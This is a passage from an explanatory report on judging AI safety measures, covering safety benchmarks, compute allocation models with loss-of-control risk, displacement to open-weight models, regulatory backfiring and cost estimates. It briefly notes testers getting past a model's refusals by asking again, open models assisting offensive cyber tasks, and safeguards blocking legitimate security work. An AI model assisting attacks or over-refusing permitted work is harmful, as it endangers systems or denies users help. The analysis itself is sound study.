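The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 100 percent means the order is identical, and −100 percent means it is reversed. If two rankings of five models differ only in the order of the top two, the correlation is 90 percent. In the table, a higher score on a test always means a safer model.

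| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people like | 78.7% |
| GPQA | It answers hard science questions | 77.7% |
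| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups of people alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists attempts to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It behaves ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests were closely tied to general ability. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. The formula used to score a test can matter as much as the subject it covers. For calibration, one common measure had a correlation of 95.5 percent with accuracy and another 20.1 percent, because the first also rewards a model for correct answers.

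A safety measure that correlates with capabilities can still be useful. Cars that drive better are probably also better at stopping for pedestrians, but we should still test whether they stop. Researchers can also compare the same model with and without a safety method, so that differences in model size don't affect the result.

Ren and colleagues reply that researchers don't keep to such rules. They say that early safety measures in image recognition controlled for general ability, but later researchers drifted towards measures that didn't. They prefer tests that control for ability by design. Their argument is a good reason to be suspicious when a company announces that its new, larger model is its safest yet, but not to reject a careful before-and-after comparison of one model.

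Some of the correlations are also imprecise. Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two answers, had a correlation of 62.1 percent. With 26 independent models, the 95 percent interval would run from roughly 30 to 80 percent, which includes values that Ren and colleagues would call low. Related models aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations may differ for current ones.

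In the study, more capable models scored better on certain safety tests, but we can't infer from this that work on those tests made any models more capable.

### Who gives up the chips

Gan models the effect of moving computing power into safety research at one company whose stock of chips doubles every six months. At full speed, the company uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. It takes 18 months to get from an AI system that can automate coding to one that outperforms top human experts, with a 75 percent chance of losing control on the way. Gan takes these last two numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and says they are not estimates.

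At each moment, the risk of catastrophe per month is

$$\lambda = \left(h + k\dot{F}\right) e^{-S}$$

where *h* is the danger of having a model at the current level for a month, *k* is the danger of each step up in capability, and $\dot{F}$ is the speed of progress. *S* is the accumulated knowledge from safety research. Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves all later risk.

In the model, capability research has diminishing returns, so halving its share of the chips slows progress by 29 percent. Because the stock of chips keeps growing, the company finishes only 4.1 months late.

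Safety research can expand without delaying new capabilities if the extra chips come from those used to serve customers. Raising safety research's share of chips from 5 to 14.8 percent this way cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent, or to about 51 percent if most of the extra research happens early. Taking the chips from capability research instead reduces risk by 25 percent more per chip, because safety knowledge has longer to build up before each new capability arrives. But it also makes customers wait longer for better models.

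The cheaper choice depends partly on how much of its computing the company already spends on capability research. Gan finds that if the share is above about 64 percent, the extra safety research should replace some capability research. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan thinks the rule applies to Anthropic. But that 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so the share spent on research could be below 64 percent.

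Gan also tests what happens if safety research spills over into capabilities, assuming each chip used for safety advances capabilities a fifth as much as a chip used for capability research. When safety gets 14.5 percent of the chips, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 58.1 percent without the spillover and to 58.7 percent with it, so the spillover cancels little of the benefit. By Gan's formulas, it also brings the end point forward by about six days.

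This reassuring result depends on safety research being productive. Gan sets its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent, a judgement taken from the same scenario. With a quarter of that productivity, the same shift of chips lowers the risk only from 97.9 to 96.8 percent. The model also includes only one company, so it doesn't cover what happens if a rival overtakes a company that slows down.

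### What one month is worth

A small invented calculation shows how the acceleration can decide whether a safety method does good. Suppose a method cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 9.5 percent but brings dangerous capability forward by one month. If a month of preparation is worth 0.3 percentage points of risk, the net gain is

$$0.5 - (1 \times 0.3) = 0.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

The method does net harm if a month is worth more than 0.5 points, or if it speeds up capabilities by more than about 1.7 months (0.5/0.3).

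Safety work can speed up or slow down AI capabilities. When Gan starts from a 10 percent risk instead of 75 percent, the 12-month pause reduces it to 3.8 percent, or by about 0.5 percentage points a month. At that rate, the method would add about as much risk as it removes.

The length of the acceleration is just as uncertain. Christiano's estimate of a few days would subtract about 0.04 points, so the method would keep nearly all of its benefit. Ten weeks, the top of the range from Habryka's multiplier, would subtract 0.7 points and turn the gain into a loss of 0.2. The ten-week figure is for ChatGPT as a whole, so an evaluator of RLHF would also have to decide how much of it to attribute to RLHF.

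The answer depends on what investors and rival companies would have done without the method, so studying the data more closely can't settle it. Christiano suspected that people credit too many events with large effects. If OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions and ChatGPT each explain most of the variation in AI investment, their shares add up to far more than 100 percent. But he later pointed out, in defence of Habryka's estimate, that the squares of independent effects add up, rather than the effects themselves. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred separate causes could each move it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100². Habryka's figure is therefore not absurd, even though ChatGPT was only one of many influences.

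If ChatGPT drew in money that investors would have spent a year later anyway, a one-month speedup in 2023 could also shrink to a few days by the time AI becomes dangerous. Christiano expects researchers to do most of their effective safety work once they have nearly dangerous systems, because they can't study the failures they want to prevent until then. If he is right, losing a month early on does much less harm than losing one near the end.

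## How people and firms respond to a safety measure

The effects of most safety measures depend partly on how people and firms respond. For example, the reactions of investors and rivals partly determined how much RLHF sped up AI. If one chatbot refuses a request, the user may try another. A company may do less safety work once the law makes a different company responsible for the result. People who feel safer may take more risks. These last three responses weaken a measure, but others can strengthen it, such as when rivals copy a safeguard.

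### Displacement

*Displacement* means that harm moves to another system or place instead of stopping. A simple formula adjusts for it:

$$\text{net reduction} = \text{gross reduction} \times (1 - d \times h)$$

Here *d* is the share of the prevented harm that moves elsewhere, and *h* is how harmful it is there compared with where it started. Suppose a filter prevents 100 harms on one chatbot and 40 percent of them move elsewhere. If they are equally harmful there, the net reduction is 100 × (1 − 0.4 × 1) = 60. If they are twice as harmful, the net reduction is 20, and if they are more than two and a half times as harmful, the filter does more harm than good. In the Character.AI example, 20 percent of teenagers moved to accounts that were five times as risky, which cancelled the whole benefit.

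Counting people instead of harm can easily give the wrong value for *d*. If 40 of 100 fraudsters switch to another chatbot, but those 40 caused 80 percent of the losses, *d* is 0.8 rather than 0.4. The most determined offenders have the most reason to try again, so a head count will often overstate the safety measure's benefit. Data on evasion, such as the jump in VPN searches during Italy's ban on ChatGPT, have the same weakness because they don't show who was searching.

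### Moving to open-weight models

For AI misuse, the most worrying destination is an open-weight model, because its developer can't monitor or restrict it after release. The value of *h* therefore depends heavily on what open-weight models can do.

The British government's AI Security Institute compared open and closed models on cyberattacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025, open models mostly lagged closed ones by 6 to 10 months.

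The research group Epoch AI gets similar results. Its *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at 6 to 7 months in October 2026, and the group had earlier measured an average lag of four months in general ability. The true gap may be wider, because *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two.

An open model may be weaker, but refusals are also less of an obstacle to using it. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, and the testers got past this by asking again. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, another open model, was well behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks but helped with them without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

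For many harms, a model that is half a year behind is capable enough. Any recent model can write a convincing fake letter from a bank, so *h* for that kind of fraud is already about 1. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users hadn't yet received the update.

Where the lag between open and closed models matters, the benefit of a filter shrinks over time. Suppose a filter on the best closed model stops 100 attacks, and 90 percent of them move to an open model that succeeds 40 percent as often (*h* = 0.4). The net reduction is 100 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.4) = 64 attacks. Six months later, open models can do what the closed model could do at the start, *h* rises to 1, and the same filter prevents only 10 attacks. Against people who are willing to switch, then, a filter mostly delays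 attacks. The delay is useful if defenders fix their software in the meantime, because the attacks then fail whichever model the attacker uses.

The share of users who move because of safeguards is much harder to estimate than the lag. Eight of the ten busiest models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, had open weights in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But open models are also cheaper. AISI estimates that one long attack run cost about $85 on Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. A company that switches to save money would have switched even without safeguards.

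Users also have reasons to stay with closed models. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that 73 percent of large enterprises have adopted closed AI and 57 percent use open models, and that those who run an open model themselves must handle its security, updates and legal compliance. A marketplace like OpenRouter could isolate the effect of safeguards by sorting requests by subject. If a closed developer tightened its cybersecurity filter and security requests to open models then rose faster than other requests, the filter would be the likely cause.

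Legitimate users also switch models when safeguards block their work. When Hugging Face was under attack, it asked closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used the open model GLM instead, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, the founders of the security firm Hacktron, give blocked requests as a reason for testing open models. They complain even more about hidden limits, because they can't tell why a model has stopped working. They have a product to sell, but their complaint is specific.

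The formula also applies to this lost help. If a filter blocks 100 useful tasks, and users complete 40 of them half as well with another model, the net loss is equivalent to 100 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 80 tasks. An evaluator who allows for displacement when counting prevented attacks should also allow for it when counting false positives.

Governments can encourage displacement by how they write their rules. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk covers certain closed models but reportedly not open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

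### Leaving the safety work to another firm

A firm can also respond to a rule by leaving more of the work to someone else. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model this with two firms. A generalist develops a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as a hospital. They act in order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both firms.
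2. The generalist pays to bring the model up to some level of safety, *g*.
3. The specialist pays to raise this to a final level, *s*, and sells the product.
4. The firms share the revenue, which is higher for a safer product.

Either firm can pull out, in which case both earn nothing. In the full model, the firms also invest in performance, but the version with only safety is enough to show the problem. If the firms split the revenue equally, their profits in the paper's example are

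$$\text{generalist: } \tfrac{1}{2}s - g^2 \qquad\qquad \text{specialist: } \tfrac{1}{2}s - (s-g)^2$$

The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last. Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25, because beyond that point another unit of safety would cost more than the half unit of revenue it would bring in. The final level is 0.50.

Now suppose a law requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, which it already exceeds. The generalist can now invest nothing and leave the specialist to meet the requirement alone. The specialist spends 0.240 and earns 0.245, so it still makes a small profit. The product ends up at 0.49, slightly less safe than before the law. Without the law, the generalist wouldn't benefit from investing nothing, because the specialist would still add only 0.25 and revenue would fall.

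The table applies the same formulas to other rules.

| Minimum safety level | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Specialist 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
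| Generalist 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Generalist 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The law that requires 0.38 reduces safety the most, by about a quarter. A requirement below 0.375 would have no effect, because the generalist would gain nothing by cutting back.

In the last row, the product is twice as safe as without regulation and both firms earn more. Both can gain because each firm gets only half of the revenue from its own safety work, so without regulation they do less than would be best for them jointly. They could promise each other to do more, but the specialist acts last and would profit from breaking its promise, so the generalist doesn't rely on it. A law that binds both firms makes the promise credible. A strict rule on the specialist alone produces an equally safe product, but it leaves the specialist with no profit, and any extra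 cost would drive it out of the market.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the specialist will backfire whenever costs have this squared form and both firms would invest in safety and performance without regulation. A rule can also backfire when it binds both firms, but not when it binds only the generalist. Rules can still backfire when the firms bargain over their shares of the revenue. In their safety-only version, the range of harmful rules is wider when the generalist gets more of the revenue.

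These results depend on the strong assumptions that safety is a single number both firms can see, that the market pays for it, and that nobody breaks the law. They also assume that the specialist never undoes the generalist's safety work, although fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. The most important assumption is that the specialist can make up for any safety work the generalist leaves out. A firm that sells software to hospitals can add a warning or a human check, but it probably can't stop the underlying model from inventing facts. If it can't, a generalist that cuts back on safety may lose the sale.

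Competition would probably weaken the effect too, since a specialist could switch to a safer supplier, but Laufer and colleagues leave this question open. The generalist would also have little reason to cut back if it sold to 300 industries and the law covered only three.

A law that applied only to firms that adapt AI models would test the theory. If the theory is right, general-purpose models sold into the regulated industry should become less safe before anyone adapts them, compared with models sold elsewhere. The firms that adapt them should spend more, and their products should cluster just above the legal minimum. Higher spending by these firms would not be enough to confirm the theory by itself, because almost any effective rule would cause it.

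Legislators respond to weak rules as well. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* considers whether such rules make stronger ones seem normal or let opponents say the problem is already solved. It finds no clear evidence for either effect.

### Taking more risks

The best-known dispute about how people respond to safety measures concerns seat belts. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously. He found that the safety rules had not reduced total road deaths, and he found some evidence that pedestrians made up a larger share of those deaths.

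Later evidence suggests a smaller offset. In 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared seat belt use across American states and found that belts saved lives, although fewer than the road safety regulator had assumed. They found no significant sign that belts made people drive more carelessly. The evidence for a large offset is stronger among professional racing drivers, who have more to gain from driving dangerously.

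A partial offset can still leave a large benefit. If a seat belt halves the chance of dying in a crash and its wearers have 20 percent more crashes, their deaths fall by 40 percent instead of 50, since 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. They would have to crash twice as often to cancel the benefit. The extra crashes also endanger pedestrians, whom the belt does not protect.

AI developers might offset more than drivers do, because they choose how powerful a system to release. Suppose a developer's gain from a system equals the system's capability, *C*, and a catastrophe would wipe out the gain. Let the chance of avoiding catastrophe be $e^{-C/S}$, where *S* is the level of safety knowledge. The developer gets the highest expected gain, $C e^{-C/S}$, by choosing *C* = *S*. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then $e^{-1}$, or 37 percent, for any *S*, because if safety researchers double *S*, the developer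 doubles *C*.

This result depends on the developer always wanting more capability. If the most it could use were *C* = 3, raising *S* to 30 would make the chance of avoiding catastrophe about 90 percent. The model also assumes that the developer would lose nothing it already values in a catastrophe. A developer with a lot to lose would not release a very dangerous system, so the first advances in safety could increase the risk by making a release seem worthwhile. Aviation probably went through something similar, since hardly anyone would have flown if aeroplanes had stayed as dangerous as the first ones.

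### Trusting AI too much

Users may also become less careful. Suppose a diagnostic tool is wrong in 10 of every 100 cases and a doctor catches 80 percent of its mistakes, so two wrong diagnoses get through. The developer then halves the error rate to 5 in 100 and adds a safety label. If the label reassures the doctor so much that she catches only 60 percent of the mistakes, two still get through (5 × 0.4), and the improvement has no net effect. If she catches only 40 percent, three get through, one more than before the improvement.

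The same problem can arise with human oversight. If a doctor will check an AI system's output, the developer may test the system less, and the doctor may check less because she assumes the developer tested it.

Accurate warnings on some content can make people trust the rest too much. In 2020, the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and his colleagues found that putting warnings on some false news headlines made people more likely to believe the false headlines that had no warning. A company that labels only some of a chatbot's doubtful answers might likewise make the unlabeled ones look more reliable than they are.

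But people may also ignore a label. In a 2025 experiment, Isabel Gallegos and her colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans policy arguments written by AI, and some participants saw a label identifying the author. Most who saw the label believed it, but it didn't significantly change how persuasive or accurate they found the argument. Because the label wasn't a safety rating, the result is only indirect evidence about safety labels.

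A more direct experiment would give everyone the same tool with the same planted errors and randomly vary whether they see a safety label, a warning or a statement that an expert has reviewed the answers. The main outcome should be how many errors people miss. Self-reported trust would be a poor substitute, because it is reasonable to trust a reliable tool more.

### When rivals copy a safeguard

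Other firms can also increase a safeguard's total effect by adopting it. Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959 and let other carmakers use its patent, so most of the people the belt has saved were probably in other makes of car. In AI, RLHF spread from early safety research to several leading companies.

When a rival copies a safety measure, it can prevent both the harms that moved to its product and the harms its product was already causing. In the earlier example, a filter prevents 100 harms on one company's chatbot, but 40 of them move to a rival's. If the rival copies the filter and stops half of those 40, the net reduction rises from 60 to 80. If the rival's chatbot was already causing 50 other harms and the filter halves those too, it prevents another 25, for a total of 105. The first company would see only 100 in its own logs.

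As with RLHF, the first company deserves credit for those 25 only for the time the rival would otherwise have gone without a filter. Rivals can also copy false positives, as Moussouris expects them to do with Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier. Companies can copy each other's low standards too, and may do so when they measure marginal risk against the least careful competitor.

Developers of open-weight models can't copy a filter in the same way, because anyone who runs the model can leave the filter out. But most people can't run the largest models themselves. The recommended setup for Kimi K3 needs 64 or more specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware, so most users depend on a company that hosts the model. These companies could add filters, which would stop casual misuse but not misuse by a group that can afford to rent the chips and run the model itself.

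## Costs and gains for the economy

Estimates of what safety rules cost the economy usually start with what companies spend to comply, such as by adding safeguards or keeping records for a regulator. They often mix this spending with three other items: lost or delayed AI use, changes in which firms enter the market and survive, and gains from avoided accidents and greater trust. Each of the four includes real losses or gains to society as well as *transfers*, which move money from one party to another without changing the total.

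Suppose a new rule costs a chatbot company $10 million in a year. It spends $4 million on staff who write the required documents, pays a $1 million fine, and loses $5 million in subscriptions because of a filter. The staff could have done other useful work, so their time is a loss to society. The fine is a transfer to the government. If subscribers who paid $4 million of the lost subscriptions move to an equally good rival, that money is a transfer too. The remaining subscribers stop using chatbots, and society loses the difference between what the service was worth to them and what it cost to run. The company lost $10 million, but society may have lost only about half as much.

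| Item | Loss or gain to society | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance spending | Time that staff and auditors could have spent on other work | Fines, and any part of an auditor's fee above what she could earn elsewhere |
| Lost or delayed use | Tasks that people do later, worse or not at all | Subscriptions that move to a rival |
| Entry and competition | Useful products that nobody makes | Customers who move to surviving firms, and the higher prices they pay |
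| Avoided accidents and greater trust | Injuries and damage that don't happen, and use by people who would otherwise stay away | Customers who leave a less trusted firm |

### California's estimate, line by line

The California Privacy Protection Agency has written rules that require businesses to audit their cybersecurity, assess the risks of using personal data, and let people opt out of some automated decisions. *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024), prepared for the agency, estimated that an early draft of the rules would cost businesses $3.5 billion in the first year and an average of $1.0 billion a year over ten years.

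| Requirement | First year | Each later year | Basis of the first-year figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $2.0 billion | $308–615 million | Time of auditors and staff |
| Automated decisions | $835 million | $125–250 million | 240 to 360 hours of a software developer's time per business, at $91.14 an hour |
| Updates to older privacy rules | $369 million | None | Time of staff and contractors |
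| Risk assessments | $207 million | $31–62 million | 120 hours per business, at $56.40 an hour |

These figures are less precise than they look. Behnke and colleagues didn't know how many of the 52,326 covered businesses used automated decisions, so they calculated the cost for 25, 50 and 100 percent of them. The $835 million is the average of those three estimates, which range from about $360 million to $1.4 billion. For the $56.40, they averaged the hourly pay of office staff, compliance officers and lawyers, which assumes that each group does a third of the work.

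Cost estimates also depend heavily on the baseline. A full risk assessment takes months, but Behnke and colleagues counted only 120 hours because they thought existing law already required most of the work. For the same reason, they counted no lost revenue from uses of data that the draft would have prohibited.

They also list higher demand for security experts as a benefit, but acknowledge that the experts' fees are a cost to other businesses. The experts gain, but the hours they spend on audits are the main thing society gives up, so new auditing jobs shouldn't count as a separate benefit.

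In *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, a critique written for the California Chamber of Commerce, Genest and Williams (2024) argue that the actual costs are much higher. Behnke and colleagues left out health insurance and other non-wage pay, which could add more than $1 billion. They also left out companies based in other states that sell to Californians, and the cost of making decisions by hand for customers who opt out. The chamber represents businesses that would have to pay, but these objections are reasonable.

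In May 2025, the agency narrowed the draft. Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) reports that this was projected to cut first-year costs by about $2.25 billion, or 64 percent, and the costs for automated decisions by 83 percent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025) reports that the ten-year cost fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion and attributes the fall to the narrower scope.

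That is only part of the explanation. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* does describe real relief. For example, the rules on automated decisions no longer cover technology used with human involvement, and the agency expects a simpler audit to take 25 percent fewer hours. But the agency also changed a baseline assumption. It decided that all businesses should already be using a recognised security framework, because existing law requires reasonable security. It then lowered the estimated cost of an audit to match, which doesn't reduce what businesses actually pay.

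### The assumed fall in cybercrime

All the benefits that California quantified come from one calculation. Behnke and colleagues projected that Californians would report $105.2 billion of losses from seven kinds of cybercrime in 2036. They assumed that victims report only 20 percent of losses, which raises the total to $526 billion. They also assumed that the rules would cut that total by 12.6 percent, which gives a benefit of $66.3 billion in that year.

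Genest and Williams found that Behnke and colleagues had miscalculated the projection by dividing the total past growth in losses by the number of years and then compounding the result. For example, if losses rise from 100 to 400 over eight years, dividing the 300 percent increase by eight gives 37.5 percent a year, but compounding that rate for eight years turns 100 into almost 1,280. The correct rate is about 19 percent. With corrected rates, Genest and Williams projected losses of $9.2 billion in 2036 instead of $105.2 billion.

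If everything else in the calculation stays the same, the benefit in 2036 falls from $66.3 billion to about $5.8 billion, which is still far above the roughly $464 million that the rules would cost businesses that year on the original estimates. Reducing cybercrime by only 1 percent would cover that cost. So the mistake doesn't by itself justify Genest and Williams's conclusion that the rules would probably cause a large net loss. Their case depends more on costs that they admit are hard to quantify, and on whether the rules would reduce cybercrime at all.

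The evidence that they would is thin. The 12.6 percent comes from an IBM survey in which data breaches cost more at organisations that were badly out of compliance with security rules. Those organisations may differ from others in many ways, and businesses that already comply can't save the same 12.6 percent. Behnke and colleagues also cite a study in which better audits were associated with more "mature" risk management, but Genest and Williams point out that it found no evidence of fewer successful attacks. Maturity is a surrogate outcome, like the suppressed heartbeats in the heart drug trial.

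The California Department of Finance (2024) generally accepted the method but questioned some of the results, asking why the rules would first cut investment in the state by 5.5 percent and then raise it by nearly 36 percent by 2036. Its letter gives the average benefit as $18.6 billion a year, or $186 billion over ten years.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's final *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* puts the benefits at $282 billion, an increase even though the rules had become weaker. The ten-year period now starts a year later, so it drops a year with $1.5 billion in benefits and adds one with $111 billion. That change more than accounts for the increase. The estimated benefits still grow by almost 70 percent a year, so the agency apparently didn't adopt Genest and Williams's correction.

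The form also compares the rules with a less strict alternative that costs more ($7.8 billion) and a stricter one that brings smaller benefits ($186 billion). This makes little sense unless the agency updated its figures for the rules but not for the alternatives. Only the cost side of the estimate is usable, and it is rough.

### The dispute over the EU AI Act

The argument in Europe was about costs. For the European Commission's 2021 assessment of its draft AI Act, Andrea Renda and his colleagues estimated what complying would cost a company with one high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants. They assumed the system cost €170,000 to develop.

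| Requirement | Cost |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Total | €29,277, or 17 percent of the development cost |

A few months later, Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. He relied on the same study but applied the 17 percent to all spending on AI. The Act's expensive requirements cover only high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5 to 15 percent of all AI systems. If the share is 10 percent, his estimate falls to about €3 billion.

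Renda's team also objected that 17 percent was a maximum, for a company not already doing any of the required work. The Commission expected compliance to cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for the same €170,000 system, and verification to cost another €3,000 to €7,500. As in California, much of the gap between the estimates depends on what analysts think companies would do without the law.

Mueller's other well-known figure, up to €400,000 for a small business, is easier to defend. A company without a quality management system might pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to run it. A maker of medical devices probably has one already, but a start-up with ten employees probably doesn't, so an average cost per system doesn't show how much harder the Act could be on new firms.

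All of these are forecasts about a draft. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a package of amendments, known as the Omnibus, to reduce the burden. It estimated that simpler technical documentation for small and medium-sized firms would save at least €225 million a year, according to Eunews (2025). The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives a larger figure, up to €5 billion by 2029, for the whole package of digital rules. Both figures count only what businesses save on administration. A full account would subtract any protection the removed paperwork provided.

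We can't learn much from these estimates about the frontier-AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, which target the few companies that build the most powerful models. If ten such companies each hired 20 people at $300,000 a year to comply, they would spend a total of $60 million a year, less than 2 percent of the first-year cost in California's original privacy estimate. For laws like these, a short delay to an important model could easily matter more than the cost of compliance.

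### Apps after the GDPR

Economists have better evidence on how an earlier law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), affected entry and competition. It took effect in May 2018. In 2022, Rebecca Janssen and three other economists published a study of 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. Using a model of the market, the economists estimated that the law reduced both app use and the benefit to users by about a third in the long run.

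The loss is large even though many of the apps that left had few users, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. If 1,000 new apps normally produce 10 hits and only 500 appear, users lose about five hits.

The study had no clean comparison group, because the law covered any app offered to Europeans, so it relies largely on timing. It also leaves out the value of the privacy that users gained.

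The law also shifted business towards large firms, at least for a while. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that, one week after the law took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They mostly kept the biggest suppliers, including Google and Facebook, so the market became 17 percent more concentrated. Most of the change had faded by the end of 2018. This was partly a transfer between suppliers, but weaker competition may still harm users later.

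How well the GDPR results apply to AI depends on who has to comply. A hobbyist whose app earns nothing may close it to avoid consulting a lawyer, and a small firm that adapts an AI model for schools might make a similar choice. A frontier developer with billions in revenue won't leave the market to avoid writing a safety report. The GDPR studies are therefore a serious warning about rules for the many firms that use AI, but weak evidence about laws that apply only to the largest developers.

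### What free AI services are worth to users

Companies' lost sales are a poor measure of what users lose, since most people pay little or nothing for chatbots. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, instead measured users' *willingness to accept*, the smallest payment for which they would give something up. The researchers asked American users whether they would go without all AI tools for a month for a sum of money. Each person saw one sum, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500.

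From the answers, the researchers estimated $A(p)$, the share of users who would accept an offer of $p$ dollars. The average value per user is then

$$\int_0^{500} \left[1 - A(p)\right] dp$$

In March 2026, the average value per user was $124.50 a month. Multiplying by 12 months and 115 million users gives $172 billion a year. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* has since raised the estimate to $183 billion for July 2026, compared with $116 billion a year earlier. The increase since March came from new users, because the value per user fell slightly.

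The median user in March valued these tools at about $11, far below the average. Using the median instead would give a total of only about $16 billion. The average is the right number for calculating a total, but it depends heavily on a small group of users. If six of ten users would give up the tools for $10, three for $100 and one for $1,000, the average is $136 and the median is $10. A safeguard that annoys only the $1,000 user could therefore reduce the total value more than one that annoys the other nine.

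Nobody in the survey had to give anything up, and people often answer differently when real money is at stake. The $500 cap, by contrast, biases the estimate downward, because 12 percent of users refused even that amount. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also warn that losing AI for a year might be more than 12 times as bad as losing it for a month. They count neither the profits of AI companies nor harms such as addiction.

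The bigger problem for judging safety measures is that the question is about losing every AI tool at once. If a filter blocks 1 percent of requests, we can't infer that it costs users 1 percent of $183 billion, because many of them will get the answer from another chatbot. The $183 billion is a reasonable starting point for estimating what users would lose under a total ban, but nearly every real measure removes much less.

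### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5, a leading model launched days earlier, and to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. The government cited national security. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and that the company disabled both models for all customers in response. Fable 5 was offline for about 18 days.

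Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, which they feared would slow defenders in finding and fixing software flaws. Mozilla, for example, had used an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find 271 flaws that it fixed in one version of Firefox. Peter Swire, a former adviser to the Clinton and Obama administrations, warned that blocking allies' access to the best tools could leave their critical infrastructure, such as major European banks, poorly defended, which would damage the United States' own security. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey worried that customers abroad would gradually stop relying on American companies and turn to Chinese ones.

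Like Italy's ban on ChatGPT, the suspension was sudden and temporary, so it could serve as a natural experiment. Researchers could compare security teams that had started using Fable 5 with similar teams that hadn't, and count how many flaws each fixed before, during and after the suspension. They could also check whether foreign customers moved to Chinese models and stayed with them.

But the suspension is a worse experiment than the Italian one. Every country lost the model on the same day, so there is no unaffected country to compare with, as France and Austria were for Italy. Customers had used the model for only a few days, and they could go back to older ones. Anthropic also added a stricter classifier before it restored access, so the product differed before and after the suspension. A finding of no effect would mostly show that people can manage for 18 days without a tool they have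 barely learned to use. At the Stanford lab's rate, losing every AI tool for 18 days would cost American users about $9 billion. Losing one new model must have cost them a small fraction of that, although the figure leaves out foreign users and the flaws that stayed open.

### Products that never appear and customers who stay away

The broadest economic objection to AI rules is their *opportunity cost*, the value of what people give up when they choose something else. In the short run, firms must spend time complying and forgo some output. In the long run, a rule may also prevent some products from ever being made. Official estimates based on staff hours leave out the value of those products, and surveys can't measure it because the products have no customers to ask.

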